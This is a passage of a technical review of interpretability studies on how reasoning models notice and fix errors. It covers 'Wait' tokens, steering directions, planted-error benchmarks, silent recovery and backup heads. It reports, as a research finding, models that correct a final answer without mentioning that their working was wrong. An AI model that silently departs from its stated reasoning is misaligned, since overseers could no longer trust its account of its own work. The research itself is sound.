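Macar and colleagues also tested whether improving these reports would improve related abilities. They trained a single vector, added at layer 29 in every run, to make Gemma report injections correctly. On 100 concepts not used in training, the detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points, still with no false alarms.

The improvement didn't extend to detecting errors. Gemma's accuracy at spotting made-up claims (hallucinations) changed by between −3.0 and +0.9 points on three kinds of text. The share of passages it recognised as inserted into its replies by the experimenters fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. Its answers in that test were less than half as long as before, and Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly made Gemma's style more assertive, so that it claims to have written whatever it is shown.

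## Following and steering the step that produces "Wait"

Gemma's circuit for reporting an injection ends with the word "Yes" or "No". Reasoning models most often mark a correction with "Wait", so researchers can start from that word and work backwards to whatever makes it likely. This approach has found the clearest output stage so far but has revealed much less about detection, because most of the studies looked for causes of the word rather than responses to errors.

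### A direction for errors or for "Wait"

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small model that DeepSeek trained on solutions written by its much larger reasoning model, R1. In a weekend project, one researcher cut off the small model's solutions to mathematics problems about halfway through, at the end of a sentence or line, and made a copy of each with the last number changed. The researcher then measured how much this error raised the logits of words such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually" at the start of the next step, and kept the roughly 21,000 pairs, out of about 49,000, in which the average rise was more than 3.

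Activation patching showed that the effect of the error built up over many layers, but patching the residual stream at layer 20 already transferred most of it. Patching only the part of the stream along one direction, the difference between the average states for altered and unaltered solutions, also transferred most of the effect. Holding this part at a high value made the model correct itself when it had made no mistake, while holding it at a low value made the model leave mistakes uncorrected, such as the claim that Tokyo is the capital of France.

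The direction points partly towards "Wait" and "But" in the output matrix, so it could raise their logits without further processing. The total effect of a change *Δ* at layer 20 has two parts:

*change in logit = w · Δ + contribution of later layers*

Here *w* is the row of the output matrix for "Wait", and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. The first term is the direct effect, which reaches the output through the residual stream with the outputs of the later attention and MLP layers held fixed. The researcher measured the direct effect separately and found that most of the total effect came through the later layers.

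So the direction represents more than the word "Wait", but it could still be an early part of the output stage that later layers turn into the word.

The researcher had the same worry and gave two replies. First, most natural corrections begin with "Wait", so a general error signal would act mainly through that word. Second, when the researcher suppressed the direction, the model ignored the error instead of opening the correction with a different word. The second reply is weaker than it looks because the researcher had selected the pairs using several correction words at once, so suppressing the direction probably suppressed the alternatives too.

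The timing is better evidence for a detector, because the direction became more active at the altered number itself, before the model reached a point where it could write "Wait". In the model's own solutions, the strongest activity the researcher found was on a clear error that the model never corrected, though this is a single example. An altered number is also unexpected, so the surprise signal that G. and Lindsey found in a Llama model might respond in the same way.

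The researcher kept only the errors that made correction words more likely, which selected for cases where detection and "Wait" occur together. The 28,000 discarded pairs would make a good test. If the direction also responds to those errors, it detects errors whether or not the model is about to produce a correction word.

### Features that promote the word

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, searched for the causes of "Wait" without deciding beforehand what they should represent. They used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that reads two models at once. They ran a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the base model it came from on the same text, and combined the two residual streams after layer 15 into one list of feature activities:

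*f = φ(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + b)*

Here *h₁* and *h₂* are the two models' states; *E₁*, *E₂* and *b* are learned parameters; and *φ* sets negative values to zero. Each feature also has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's state. If the direction for the reasoning model is long and the one for the base model has a length close to zero, fine-tuning probably created the feature.

For each of the 32,768 features, Troitskii and colleagues estimated how much the probability of "Wait" would fall if they set the feature to zero just before the word appeared. They then examined the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

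The features that raised the probability of "Wait" were mostly active on "wait" and "But". Steering towards them often produced strings like "WaitWait", and steering away from them made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that many of these features simply help produce the token. The features that lowered the probability were more varied. Some led the model to return to an earlier approach or admit that it didn't know something, and others were active as it finished. A larger share of this group belonged only to the reasoning model, so fine-tuning may also have taught the model when not to say "Wait". However, the method for sorting features by model is imperfect, and all the steering examples come from one prompt, about finding three primes that add up to 100.

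On 100 mathematics problems, steering with each of three features that lowered the probability of "Wait" left accuracy within three percentage points of the original 81%. Steering with a feature that raised the probability reduced accuracy to 61%. Making "Wait" more likely evidently doesn't guarantee better checking, although a comparison with random features of the same strength would show how much of the loss came from steering in general.

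A feature that responds to the word "wait" is easy to mistake for one that represents reflection. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) started with features that were much more active in reasoning text than in other text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words that activated it most strongly into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45–90% of the features.

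They also explain why sparse autoencoders would favour such features. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction but penalises total activity:

*minimise ‖h − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)*

If the directions in *W* are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the penalty shrinks every coefficient by *λ*/2 and sets those smaller than *λ*/2 to zero. Suppose that the word "wait" adds 3 along one direction, while the reasoning behind it has the same total strength spread over 900 directions, or about 0.1 in each. With *λ* = 1, the word keeps a coefficient of 2.5 and almost all of the reasoning is lost. Real autoencoders are less tidy, but the example shows how a dictionary can keep the restart phrase while losing the reasoning that caused it.

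### An output stage in a 7B model

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) isolated what fine-tuning had changed in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They put the base model's MLP layers back into the reasoning model and trained a sparse set of features, called an adapter, to supply the difference. Each feature therefore describes part of the change.

In one problem, the model correctly concluded that two number bases add up to 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this prediction backwards. The largest contributions came from features that directly promote hesitation words. These features received input from "template" features, which are active only on the formatting tokens around the prompt, and from the base model's representations. The number 70 made no meaningful contribution, and no adapter feature seemed to check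 the answer or express uncertainty.

They then identified all the features of these two kinds, 5,623 out of 229,000, and removed or added them.

| Adapter features present | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All | 5.5 |
| All except the hesitation and template features | 0.5 |
| Template features only | 0.2 |
| Hesitation features only | 1.5 |
| Hesitation and template features only | 5.5 |

Hu and colleagues chose the hesitation features because they promote words such as "wait", so it isn't surprising that removing them made the word rare. The more informative result is that the two groups together restored the full rate, which neither could do alone. Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Removing the two groups also cut response length by more than half. With them removed, accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a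 set of competition problems.

These features meet the definition of an output stage for the restart phrase, but the model may still check something before it writes "Wait". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a detector could lie in the attention layers or in the MLP computation that the base model already had, because the adapter covers only changes to the MLP layers. The answer of 70 was also correct, so there was no error to detect. They found a similar pattern when the model detected a typo in a prompt, which suggests that any error signal reaches the hesitation features from outside the adapter. The direction from the weekend project could be such a signal, but nobody has shown a link between it and these features.

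### A signal older than the word

If the output stage relies on representations from the base model, some of what triggers "Wait" should exist before a model learns to reason at length. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction that fits this description. They collected 300 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and had GPT-4o mark the sentences in which the model backtracked, meaning that it abandoned one line of reasoning for another. They then ran the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same solutions and computed

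*v = average state shortly before backtracking − average state overall*

from the residual stream at layer 10. The states that worked best came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

Adding *v* to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction computed from the reasoning model's own states was about as effective, and the two directions were similar (cosine similarity 0.74). Neither made the base model backtrack. When Ward and colleagues multiplied *v* by the output matrix, the result didn't noticeably favour "wait" or "but", so *v* must act through later layers.

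This suggests that the parts of self-correction arise at different stages of training. Pretraining would supply a signal that something needs another look, and fine-tuning would connect that signal to "Wait". Results from Kou and colleagues are consistent with this. They examined models whose base versions hardly used "wait". Of the 14 that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning text, 13 adopted the word. Of the 18 trained by reinforcement learning alone, only one did, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Reinforcement learning can also remove the word. After Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "Wait" and then trained it with reinforcement learning for 400 steps, the word vanished while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

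The evidence that the older signal is a sensor is much weaker. When used as a probe, Ward and colleagues' direction was active throughout much of the text and didn't reliably predict backtracking. They did not compare its activity on correct and incorrect steps, so it might represent a tentative tone or the start of a new idea. Adding random noise also made "Wait" somewhat more common, so the reasoning model may write the word in response to many kinds of disturbance. The test of the base model counted only "wait" and "hmm", so it would have missed any doubt that the direction made the model express in other words.

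*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) gives a different account, in which the ability to act comes first and fine-tuning supplies the timing. In its experiments, a base model writes the text, directions trained inside it induce particular reasoning behaviours, and a classifier taken from a reasoning model determines when to apply them. The two accounts may be compatible, because optimising a direction to reproduce a reasoning model's next word can draw out behaviour that an average of ordinary states does not. Still, "sensor first, actuator later" is only one reading of the evidence.

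### Doubt as a possible cause

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, tested a more specific candidate for the upstream signal. Whenever one of three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer, they added a sentence asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They took the difference between the average states for high and low ratings as a confidence direction. A second direction, for commitment, separated the final proposal in each solution from earlier ones. They steered with each direction and measured the rating and the probability that the next word would be something like "Wait" or "But".

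| Direction | Effect on probability of a backtracking word | Effect on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | +0.36 to +0.42 | −3.3 to −5.2 |
| Towards high confidence | −0.22 to −0.34 | +0.9 to +1.2 |
| Away from commitment | +0.26 to +0.43 | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Towards commitment | −0.24 to −0.38 | +0.3 to +0.6 |

Steering along the confidence direction changed both measures, but steering along the commitment direction had little effect on confidence. An evaluator that feeds an output stage would produce this asymmetry, since a change in the evaluator's verdict should change the output word, but not necessarily the other way around.

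There is a simpler explanation, though. Under the logit lens, moving away from commitment favours words such as "But" and "However", and there is no reason for that to change a digit in a confidence rating. Cheng and colleagues did not block the commitment direction while steering confidence, so they haven't shown that one works through the other. Without steering, activity along the confidence direction was correlated with commitment in two models (0.49 and 0.64) but not in the third. They caution that steering doesn't show how much models use the direction when they aren't steered. *ReflCtrl* (2025) also links a direction for reflection to uncertainty, but a model can be uncertain about a correct answer, so neither result identifies an error detector.

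### Three bands of layers

In *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a complete chain of steps from the prompt to "Wait". They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same model as Hu and colleagues, and divided most of its 28 layers into three bands.

| Layers | Words found with the logit lens | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | "detailed" or "concise" | Set how long to think |
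| 16–21 | "but" and "however", or "so" and "therefore" | Choose between changing course and concluding |
| 22–27 | "Wait" and "Hmm" | Make a reflection word likely |

They found the first band by asking the model for either detailed or concise reasoning and decoding the difference between its hidden states. For the other two, they decoded the states at 535 points just before the model wrote "Wait" while solving GSM8K problems.

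To test the chain, they added "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt, or steered layers 8–15 along the direction they had found there. In the middle band, they measured

*ratio = probability of turning words / probability of concluding words*

Asking for detail, or steering towards it, raised this ratio and then the probability of reflection words in the last band. The opposite interventions lowered both. The pattern also appeared in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has its own bands, and in the 7B model on medical questions.

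The interventions are good evidence that the first band influences "Wait", but not that it detects errors. Its direction came from instructions about length, and a model steered to think for longer may write "Wait" more often after correct steps as well as wrong ones. In signal detection terms, steering this band probably lowers the criterion *c* and may leave the sensitivity *d′* unchanged. Researchers could check this by steering the band while the model continues Kou and colleagues' matched solutions with and without errors.

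The results also don't show that the middle band passes the effect on. Du and colleagues altered the prompt or the first band and measured both later bands, but they report no test that held the middle band fixed. The first band could shift the balance between "but" and "so" and separately make "Wait" more likely. Freezing the whole residual stream in layers 16–21 wouldn't rule this out, because it would block almost any signal from earlier layers. A better test would steer the first band and restore only the part of the middle layers' activity that separates turning words from concluding words. If "Wait" still became more likely, the shift in balance between "but" and "so" would be a side effect.

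The word lists may make the chain look stronger than it is. For the 7B model, the lists of turning words and reflection words both include "Wait", "wait", "But" and "Let", so a higher ratio in the middle band could partly reflect an early rise in "Wait" itself. Du and colleagues tracked this overlap in ordinary runs, but the ratio they used to measure the interventions still includes the shared words.

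Another limitation is that all 535 samples came from points where "Wait" was the next word. "But" and "so" could open almost any sentence in a solution, so the same sequence might appear before sentences that contain no reflection. Du and colleagues also did not record which samples followed an error. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that "wait" was more probable in solutions that ended with a wrong answer, but this doesn't show what prompted any particular use of the word.

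### Revising on instruction

A model may not need a detector at all when the prompt tells it what to change. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked six models to complete sentences and then revise their completions to be "clear, respectful, and non-toxic". For each model, they computed

*shift = average state over the revised answer − average state over the first answer*

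This shift was clearly aligned with a steering direction built from separate collections of toxic and non-toxic text, whereas random directions had a similarity close to zero. Asking for a more concise answer produced a weaker alignment.

Some alignment is inevitable, because the first answer is usually more toxic than the second and the hidden states reflect the text. Lee, Chang and colleagues found stronger evidence by adding the average shift while the models wrote their first answers, with no request to revise. In all six models, the shift at its best settings reduced toxicity more than the written instruction did. This comparison favours the shift, because they report its strongest effect across several layers and strengths. The result still shows that adding the shift is enough to change the content. They did not remove the shift while keeping the instruction, so they haven't shown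 that the instruction depends on it.

The same method also made good answers worse. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B to detoxify its completions, average toxicity fell from 0.57 to 0.19. When they told it to make harmless completions toxic, the score rose from 0.02 to 0.78. In the second case, the model had no fault to find and was moving its answer in the requested direction. Control engineers call this open-loop control, which means acting without measuring the result, as when a timer switches on the heating at six o'clock without a thermometer.

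Behavioural evidence also suggests that models can detoxify text without recognising which version is better. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) showed Mistral-7B pairs of its own answers, drawn at random from successive rounds of revision, and asked it to choose the less toxic one. It chose the less toxic answer less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured the reduction from the first round to the last, whereas a random pair may contain two late revisions that hardly differ. Testing the model on its first and last answers would show more directly whether it can recognise the improvements it makes.

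An instruction to be less toxic also tells the model which way to move, which a general error signal for sums does not.

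## Planting errors in the text to separate noticing from fixing

Some self-correction tasks, such as detoxifying an answer on request, don't require the model to find a fault first. To study tasks that do, researchers often insert an error into a half-written answer, let the model continue, and compare the result with a matched version that has no error or attributes the same error to someone else. They can then measure separately whether the model writes a restart phrase and whether it reaches the right answer.

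Counting restart phrases avoids the weakness of Nilayam and colleagues' measure, which counted only changed answers. If restart phrases are more common after an error than after correct text, the model has responded to the error, even when its answer stays wrong.

The results depend on how the planted text is written. Silver and colleagues planted errors in solutions that a model had begun itself and in solutions begun by another model. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, normally solved 95.2% of GSM8K problems. It solved 66.4% after an error in its own opening and only 24.0% after one in the other model's. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's tendency to check depends on its usual writing style. They also warn that a planted error may be easier to correct than one the model would make itself.

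### The same error in a user's message

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models respond to an error planted in their own reply and to the same error in a user's message. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted answer is 3. The model corrected the answer to 2 when it came from the user, but ended its turn without adding anything when the answer was in its own reply.

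Tsui used 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 GSM8K problems with errors added by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that language models had really made. The measure was whether the model reached the right final answer:

*blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)*

On the GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% of the time when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length, and was small and sometimes negative for reasoning models.

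Tsui concludes that the models have the knowledge to correct these errors but fail to use it. That is a reasonable reading for sums like 1 + 1, but the models varied widely around the average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%.

The comparison also changes the error's position in the conversation along with its apparent author. After a user's message, the model begins a new reply and can solve the problem from scratch, perhaps without noticing the mistake. After its own answer, the model is most likely to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position.

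Planted errors also make models' mistakes look more correctable than they are. When Tsui presented models' own errors as a user's, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3–10.8% of cases. Most of their errors thus went uncorrected whether they were presented as the model's or the user's, and some may have been beyond the models' ability to correct.

Training data may explain part of the blind spot. In the five ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the median examples in two large reasoning datasets contained 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, nearly all non-mathematical. The model's accuracy after its own GSM8K errors rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but its accuracy after a user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%.

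### Steering the role and adding "Wait"

Tsui next looked for an internal difference between the two versions. The direction

*d = average of (h_own − h_user)*

compares the hidden states at the last token of the error. Tsui computed it from the GSM8K problems and subtracted a multiple of it at layer 13 while the model processed an error in its own reply. This should make the model treat the text more like a user's message. The table gives accuracy when the multiple was 3.

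| Model and problems | No steering | Role direction | Random direction | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivial | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harder | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trivial | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harder | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

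The role direction beat the random one in every row, though the difference could be chance for Qwen on trivial questions. Steering the opposite way generally didn't help. At a multiple of 5, Llama sometimes corrected the error only after writing the marker that opens a new reply, as if it were responding to its own text as a message.

Both versions contain the same error, so the subtraction should cancel most of what the model represents about the error itself. The direction more plausibly affects what the model does with that information, or whether it treats its reply as finished, and is unlikely to detect errors. Tsui did not steer the models after correct answers, so we can't tell whether the direction would also make them revise those.

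Adding "Wait" after the error worked better than steering and reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% with no training. On the GSM8K problems, average accuracy across the 14 models rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error was in a user's message. "But" and "However" raised accuracy to about 60%. The experimenter supplies the word that features promoting "Wait" would otherwise have to produce, so this test covers only what happens after a restart phrase.

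Tsui measured how far "Wait" moved the hidden state along *d* to test whether the word works by changing the role. The shift was equivalent to subtracting 0.09*d* in Llama and 0.01*d* in Qwen. Subtracting a full *d* had raised Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K problems only from 1.9% to 3.4%, so a shift of 0.09*d* can hardly explain the effect of "Wait". Tsui concludes that "Wait" and subtracting *d* work by nearly independent mechanisms.

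This is good evidence about layer 13, but "Wait" could still affect the representation of role in later layers. A causal test would add the word while holding the state's component along *d* at its original value in every later layer. If the model still corrected the error, the word's effect wouldn't depend on the role direction.

The success of "Wait" doesn't show that the model noticed the error either. The word keeps the reply from ending, and any other continuation might help too. It is also a hint that something is wrong. Half of the trivial questions, such as which of two numbers is smaller, have only two possible answers, so a model would correct the error just by switching its answer.

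### Corrections that the reasoning doesn't show

A reasoning model can correct an error in its working or only in its final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution and stop just after an arithmetic mistake. They placed this opening at the start of a model's working, then let the model finish the working and write the final answer.

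In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text says 3 + 4 = 6. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then subtracted 6 from 16 and concluded that Janet makes $20. In its final answer, however, it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct total of $18, without mentioning the earlier error.

Silent recovery, where the working reaches a wrong conclusion but the final answer is right, was common in the three distilled R1 models, which have 8 to 32 billion parameters. It occurred in 55–78% of their runs on GSM8K problems and 41–59% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, they corrected the error within the working in under 6% of runs. Qwen3-4B did so more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K runs, but it also recovered silently in 20.1%.

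Phan and colleagues attribute the silent recoveries to a "hidden critique ability" that detects the error. A simpler explanation is that the model redoes the calculation when it writes the final answer. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers and names to rule out memorised answers, and the models still recovered silently in 49–72% of runs. The team also hid the question while the model wrote its final answer, to test whether it was solving the problem afresh. The R1 models still recovered in 41–67% of GSM8K runs, and Qwen3-4B in 12%.

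The model can still redo the sum when the question is hidden, because the flawed working includes the facts that Janet eats 3 eggs and uses 4 more for muffins. In its final answer, the model added these numbers again. In another variant, Phan and colleagues ended the working immediately after the planted mistake. Silent recoveries on GSM8K then rose to 67–81% across the four models, as one would expect if the models were solving the problem in the final answer.

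The models' own mistakes support the same conclusion. In ordinary GSM8K runs with an error in the working, the final answer was right only about 5–11% of the time. A model that gets a step wrong will probably get it wrong again, whereas none of these models would normally make an error like the planted 3 + 4 = 6. Recalculation therefore explains why models recover more often from planted errors than from their own without assuming an error detector, although it doesn't rule one out.

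Another variant, in which Phan and colleagues added a single "Wait" after the planted error, separates announcing a correction from making one. In the egg problem, the model wrote that something didn't seem right, checked that 10 × 2 = 20, and kept its total of $20. It then gave $18 as the final answer without mentioning the change.

### A direction taken from the recoveries

To find an internal basis for the recoveries, Phan and colleagues compared two sets of final answers to the same 1,000 questions. Both sets were correct, but one followed flawed working and the other followed correct working. The "critique vector" is the difference between their average hidden states:

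*v = average state in silent recoveries − average state in ordinary runs*

The vector promoted "Wait" and "however" under the logit lens in R1-32B, and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B. A probe separated the two sets almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 on GSM8K.

The probe might only be detecting that the working contains an error. To check this, Phan and colleagues applied it to runs in which both the working and the final answer were wrong. It classified 64–68% of these as recoveries, compared with about 99% of real recoveries. They consider 64–68% close to the 50% expected by chance and conclude that the probe captures recovery. But the baseline should be near 0%, because a probe with near-perfect scores should classify almost no ordinary runs as recoveries. Flawed working alone therefore seems to account for most of the rise from near 0% to about 99%.

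A second probe, trained to separate successful from failed recoveries, had AUROCs of 0.89–0.99 on GSM8K. This comparison removes the difference in the working, but the researchers averaged the hidden states over the final answer. By then the model has written either 7 or 6, so the probe may be detecting the outcome instead of whatever produced it.

The steering tests are more informative. Phan and colleagues added or subtracted the critique vector *v* while the models looked for the first mistake in other people's solutions. Across four models and two benchmarks, adding it always raised accuracy, by 1.3 to 7.3 percentage points, and subtracting it always lowered accuracy, by 1.5 to 5.1 points. As a control, they steered with the input vector for the word "wrong", which changed accuracy by −5.0 to +3.7 points with no consistent direction. A single change of two or three points is therefore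 weak evidence, but it is much harder to attribute to chance that *v* had the expected effect in all sixteen comparisons.

Steering also affected recovery from planted errors. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reached the right answer on 77% of the altered GSM8K problems. Adding the vector raised this to nearly 90%, and subtracting it reduced it to just over 50%. The vector also changed accuracy on unaltered problems, so its effect isn't specific to planted errors. The size of the change on unaltered problems is uncertain, because the paper gives Qwen3-4B's unsteered accuracy on them as 96.0% in one table and 57.7% in another.

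These tests show that the vector can change how well a model finds and corrects errors, but not how it does so. It might strengthen an evaluator, or it might make restart phrases more likely, giving the model more chances to check. In a steered example, R1-32B wrote "Wait, hold on!" before it found a mistake in a sum. Phan and colleagues counted correct final answers, so their recovery results don't show whether silent correction got stronger or visible corrections became more frequent. Comparing how often restart phrases appear in steered and unsteered runs, after both correct and incorrect steps, would help distinguish these explanations.

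### What the word signals and what it changes

Kou and colleagues included the error-free condition that the other two studies lack. They found the same trend in OLMo-3 during reinforcement learning whether they counted "wait" alone or any restart phrase, including "hmm" and "actually". For any restart phrase, *d′* rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and the criterion *c* fell from 0.11 to −0.24, which implies that the phrases followed about 57% of errors before training and 78% after it. False alarms rose only from 34.7% to 37.8%.

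Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that the phrases would become more common and less informative. But the result depends on the model's training history. In versions of OLMo-3 that had already learned from worked examples, reinforcement learning barely changed how common or how informative the phrases were.

A better alarm doesn't necessarily lead to more repairs, so Kou and colleagues also tested what the word does. They took steps that a judge model had labelled correct, inserted either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next,", and let the model continue. Their main measure was whether the continuation gave a different value for the quantity in the last step. In the final version of the model, "Wait," changed 1.2 percentage points fewer values than "Next,", with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 2.0. (A summary table in the paper gives −2.3 points, also with an interval that includes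 zero.)

The judge model, by contrast, labelled 20.8% of the continuations after "Wait," as revisions, compared with 5.5% after "Next,". Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%.

Neither measure is reliable enough to settle the question. Kou and colleagues had another model check 50 of the supposed value changes, and it confirmed only five. They also had expert annotators label 40 continuations, and the judge identified only 26.8% of those the experts called revisions. They therefore call the value-change result uninformative and the experiment inconclusive. A judge can also be misleading about trends. In a separate sample of 60 sentences, the same judge's labels showed revisions becoming rarer during reinforcement learning, while the experts' labels showed them becoming more common.

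### Why "Wait" seems to work in one study and not in another

Kou and colleagues tested a different situation from Tsui and counted different things, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with Tsui's finding that the same word fixed most of the wrong answers.

| Experiment | Text before the continuation | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui: "Wait" or nothing | An error | Right final answers | 79.6% with "Wait", 18.3% without (GSM8K) |
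| Phan and colleagues: no word added | An error | Right final answers after wrong working | 55–78% (R1 models, GSM8K) |
| Kou and colleagues: no word added | An error or a correct step | Restart phrases | *d′* from 0.57 to 1.09 during training |
| Kou and colleagues: "Wait," or "Next," | A correct step | Changed values | −1.2 points |
| Kou and colleagues: "Wait," or "Next," | A correct step | Revisions, according to a judge | +15.3 points |

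If a model responds to "Wait," by checking a correct step and confirming it, the value stays unchanged, as it should. A judge might still label the check as a revision. If the step contained an error, the same check would change the value, and Tsui would count the result as a correction. Both findings could therefore come from a model that checks its work after "Wait," and changes the answer only when the check fails.

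The judge's labels offer some support for this explanation. The model replaced a correct value with a wrong one in under 1.5% of the revisions that the judge identified after "Wait,". But the judge is the weakest part of the experiment. Tsui's results have a different gap. Tsui compared "Wait" with adding nothing and with other words that suggest a change of course, but not with a neutral word such as "Next,", so much of the improvement could come from keeping the reply going.

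One experiment could address both problems. Researchers would insert "Wait," and "Next," after matched correct and incorrect steps, then check by hand whether the model flagged the step as a possible error and whether it changed the value. If "Wait," mainly keeps the model writing, "Next," should repair about as many errors. If "Wait," triggers an evaluation, it should repair more errors than "Next," and leave correct values unchanged. If it only makes the model more likely to change its answer, it should also introduce errors into correct steps.

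## What ablation misses when other components compensate

Removing a real error detector can leave a model's behaviour unchanged if another component does the same job. The removal can also have a smaller effect than expected because later layers compensate for it. In both cases, the ablation understates what the detector does in the intact model.

### Two detectors for one restart

Suppose a model restarts after 40% of its errors, and either of two detectors is enough to trigger a restart. Ablating either one alone leaves the restart rate at 40%. Ablating both stops every restart, so the joint effect is 40 percentage points even though the two single effects add up to zero.

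If A and B must both respond, ablating either one stops every restart. The single effects then add up to 80 points, twice as many as there are to lose. The mismatch is called an interaction:

*interaction = joint effect − effect of A − effect of B*

The table gives the fall in the restart rate, in percentage points.

| How the detectors combine | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
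| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| Both are needed | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Each adds its own share | 25 | 15 | 40 | 0 |

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) separates two situations that both fit the first row. In one, two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it alone. In the other, the first rock breaks the bottle before the second arrives, but the second would have broken it if the first had missed. Likewise, B might respond to every error alongside A, or become active only when A is removed. Mueller recommends activating components as well as removing them, since switching on either of two redundant detectors during a correct solution should produce a restart.

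Silent backups were already known in 2024, but Mueller knew of no confirmed case of a large language model having components that were redundant while all were active. When several components promote the same output, each usually adds a measurable amount to it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for all three arrangements in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing a name. They classed connections as "either is enough" if restoring them mattered but breaking them did not. Removing one such connection had little effect, partly because of how they had sorted them. The more informative finding is that connections in the "either" group almost always came from components with the same function, while those in the "both" group typically came from components with different functions.

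### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. The term refers to changes inside the network after an ablation, not to a model revising its text.

The best-known case is in the same GPT-2 circuit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three of the circuit's Name Mover Heads. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 0.28, from 2.57. When they also removed eight known backup heads, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

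Testing every combination of heads would take far too long. Gong and colleagues instead measured each remaining head's ablation effect twice, with the three Name Movers present and with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking picked out the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing. The method needs a known set of components to start from, which studies of self-correction often lack.

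Wang and colleagues, who discovered the backups, suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had produced them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave the model factual statements to complete, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on another prompt. They measured how much each later layer directly raised or lowered the logit of the model's original answer.

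When McGrath et al. ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer's logit. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the answer's logit, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

### Repair without a replacement

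The second change can happen without another component taking over. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the first component removes the 1, but it also removes the −0.7, because the later component has nothing left to cancel. The logit falls by only 0.3.

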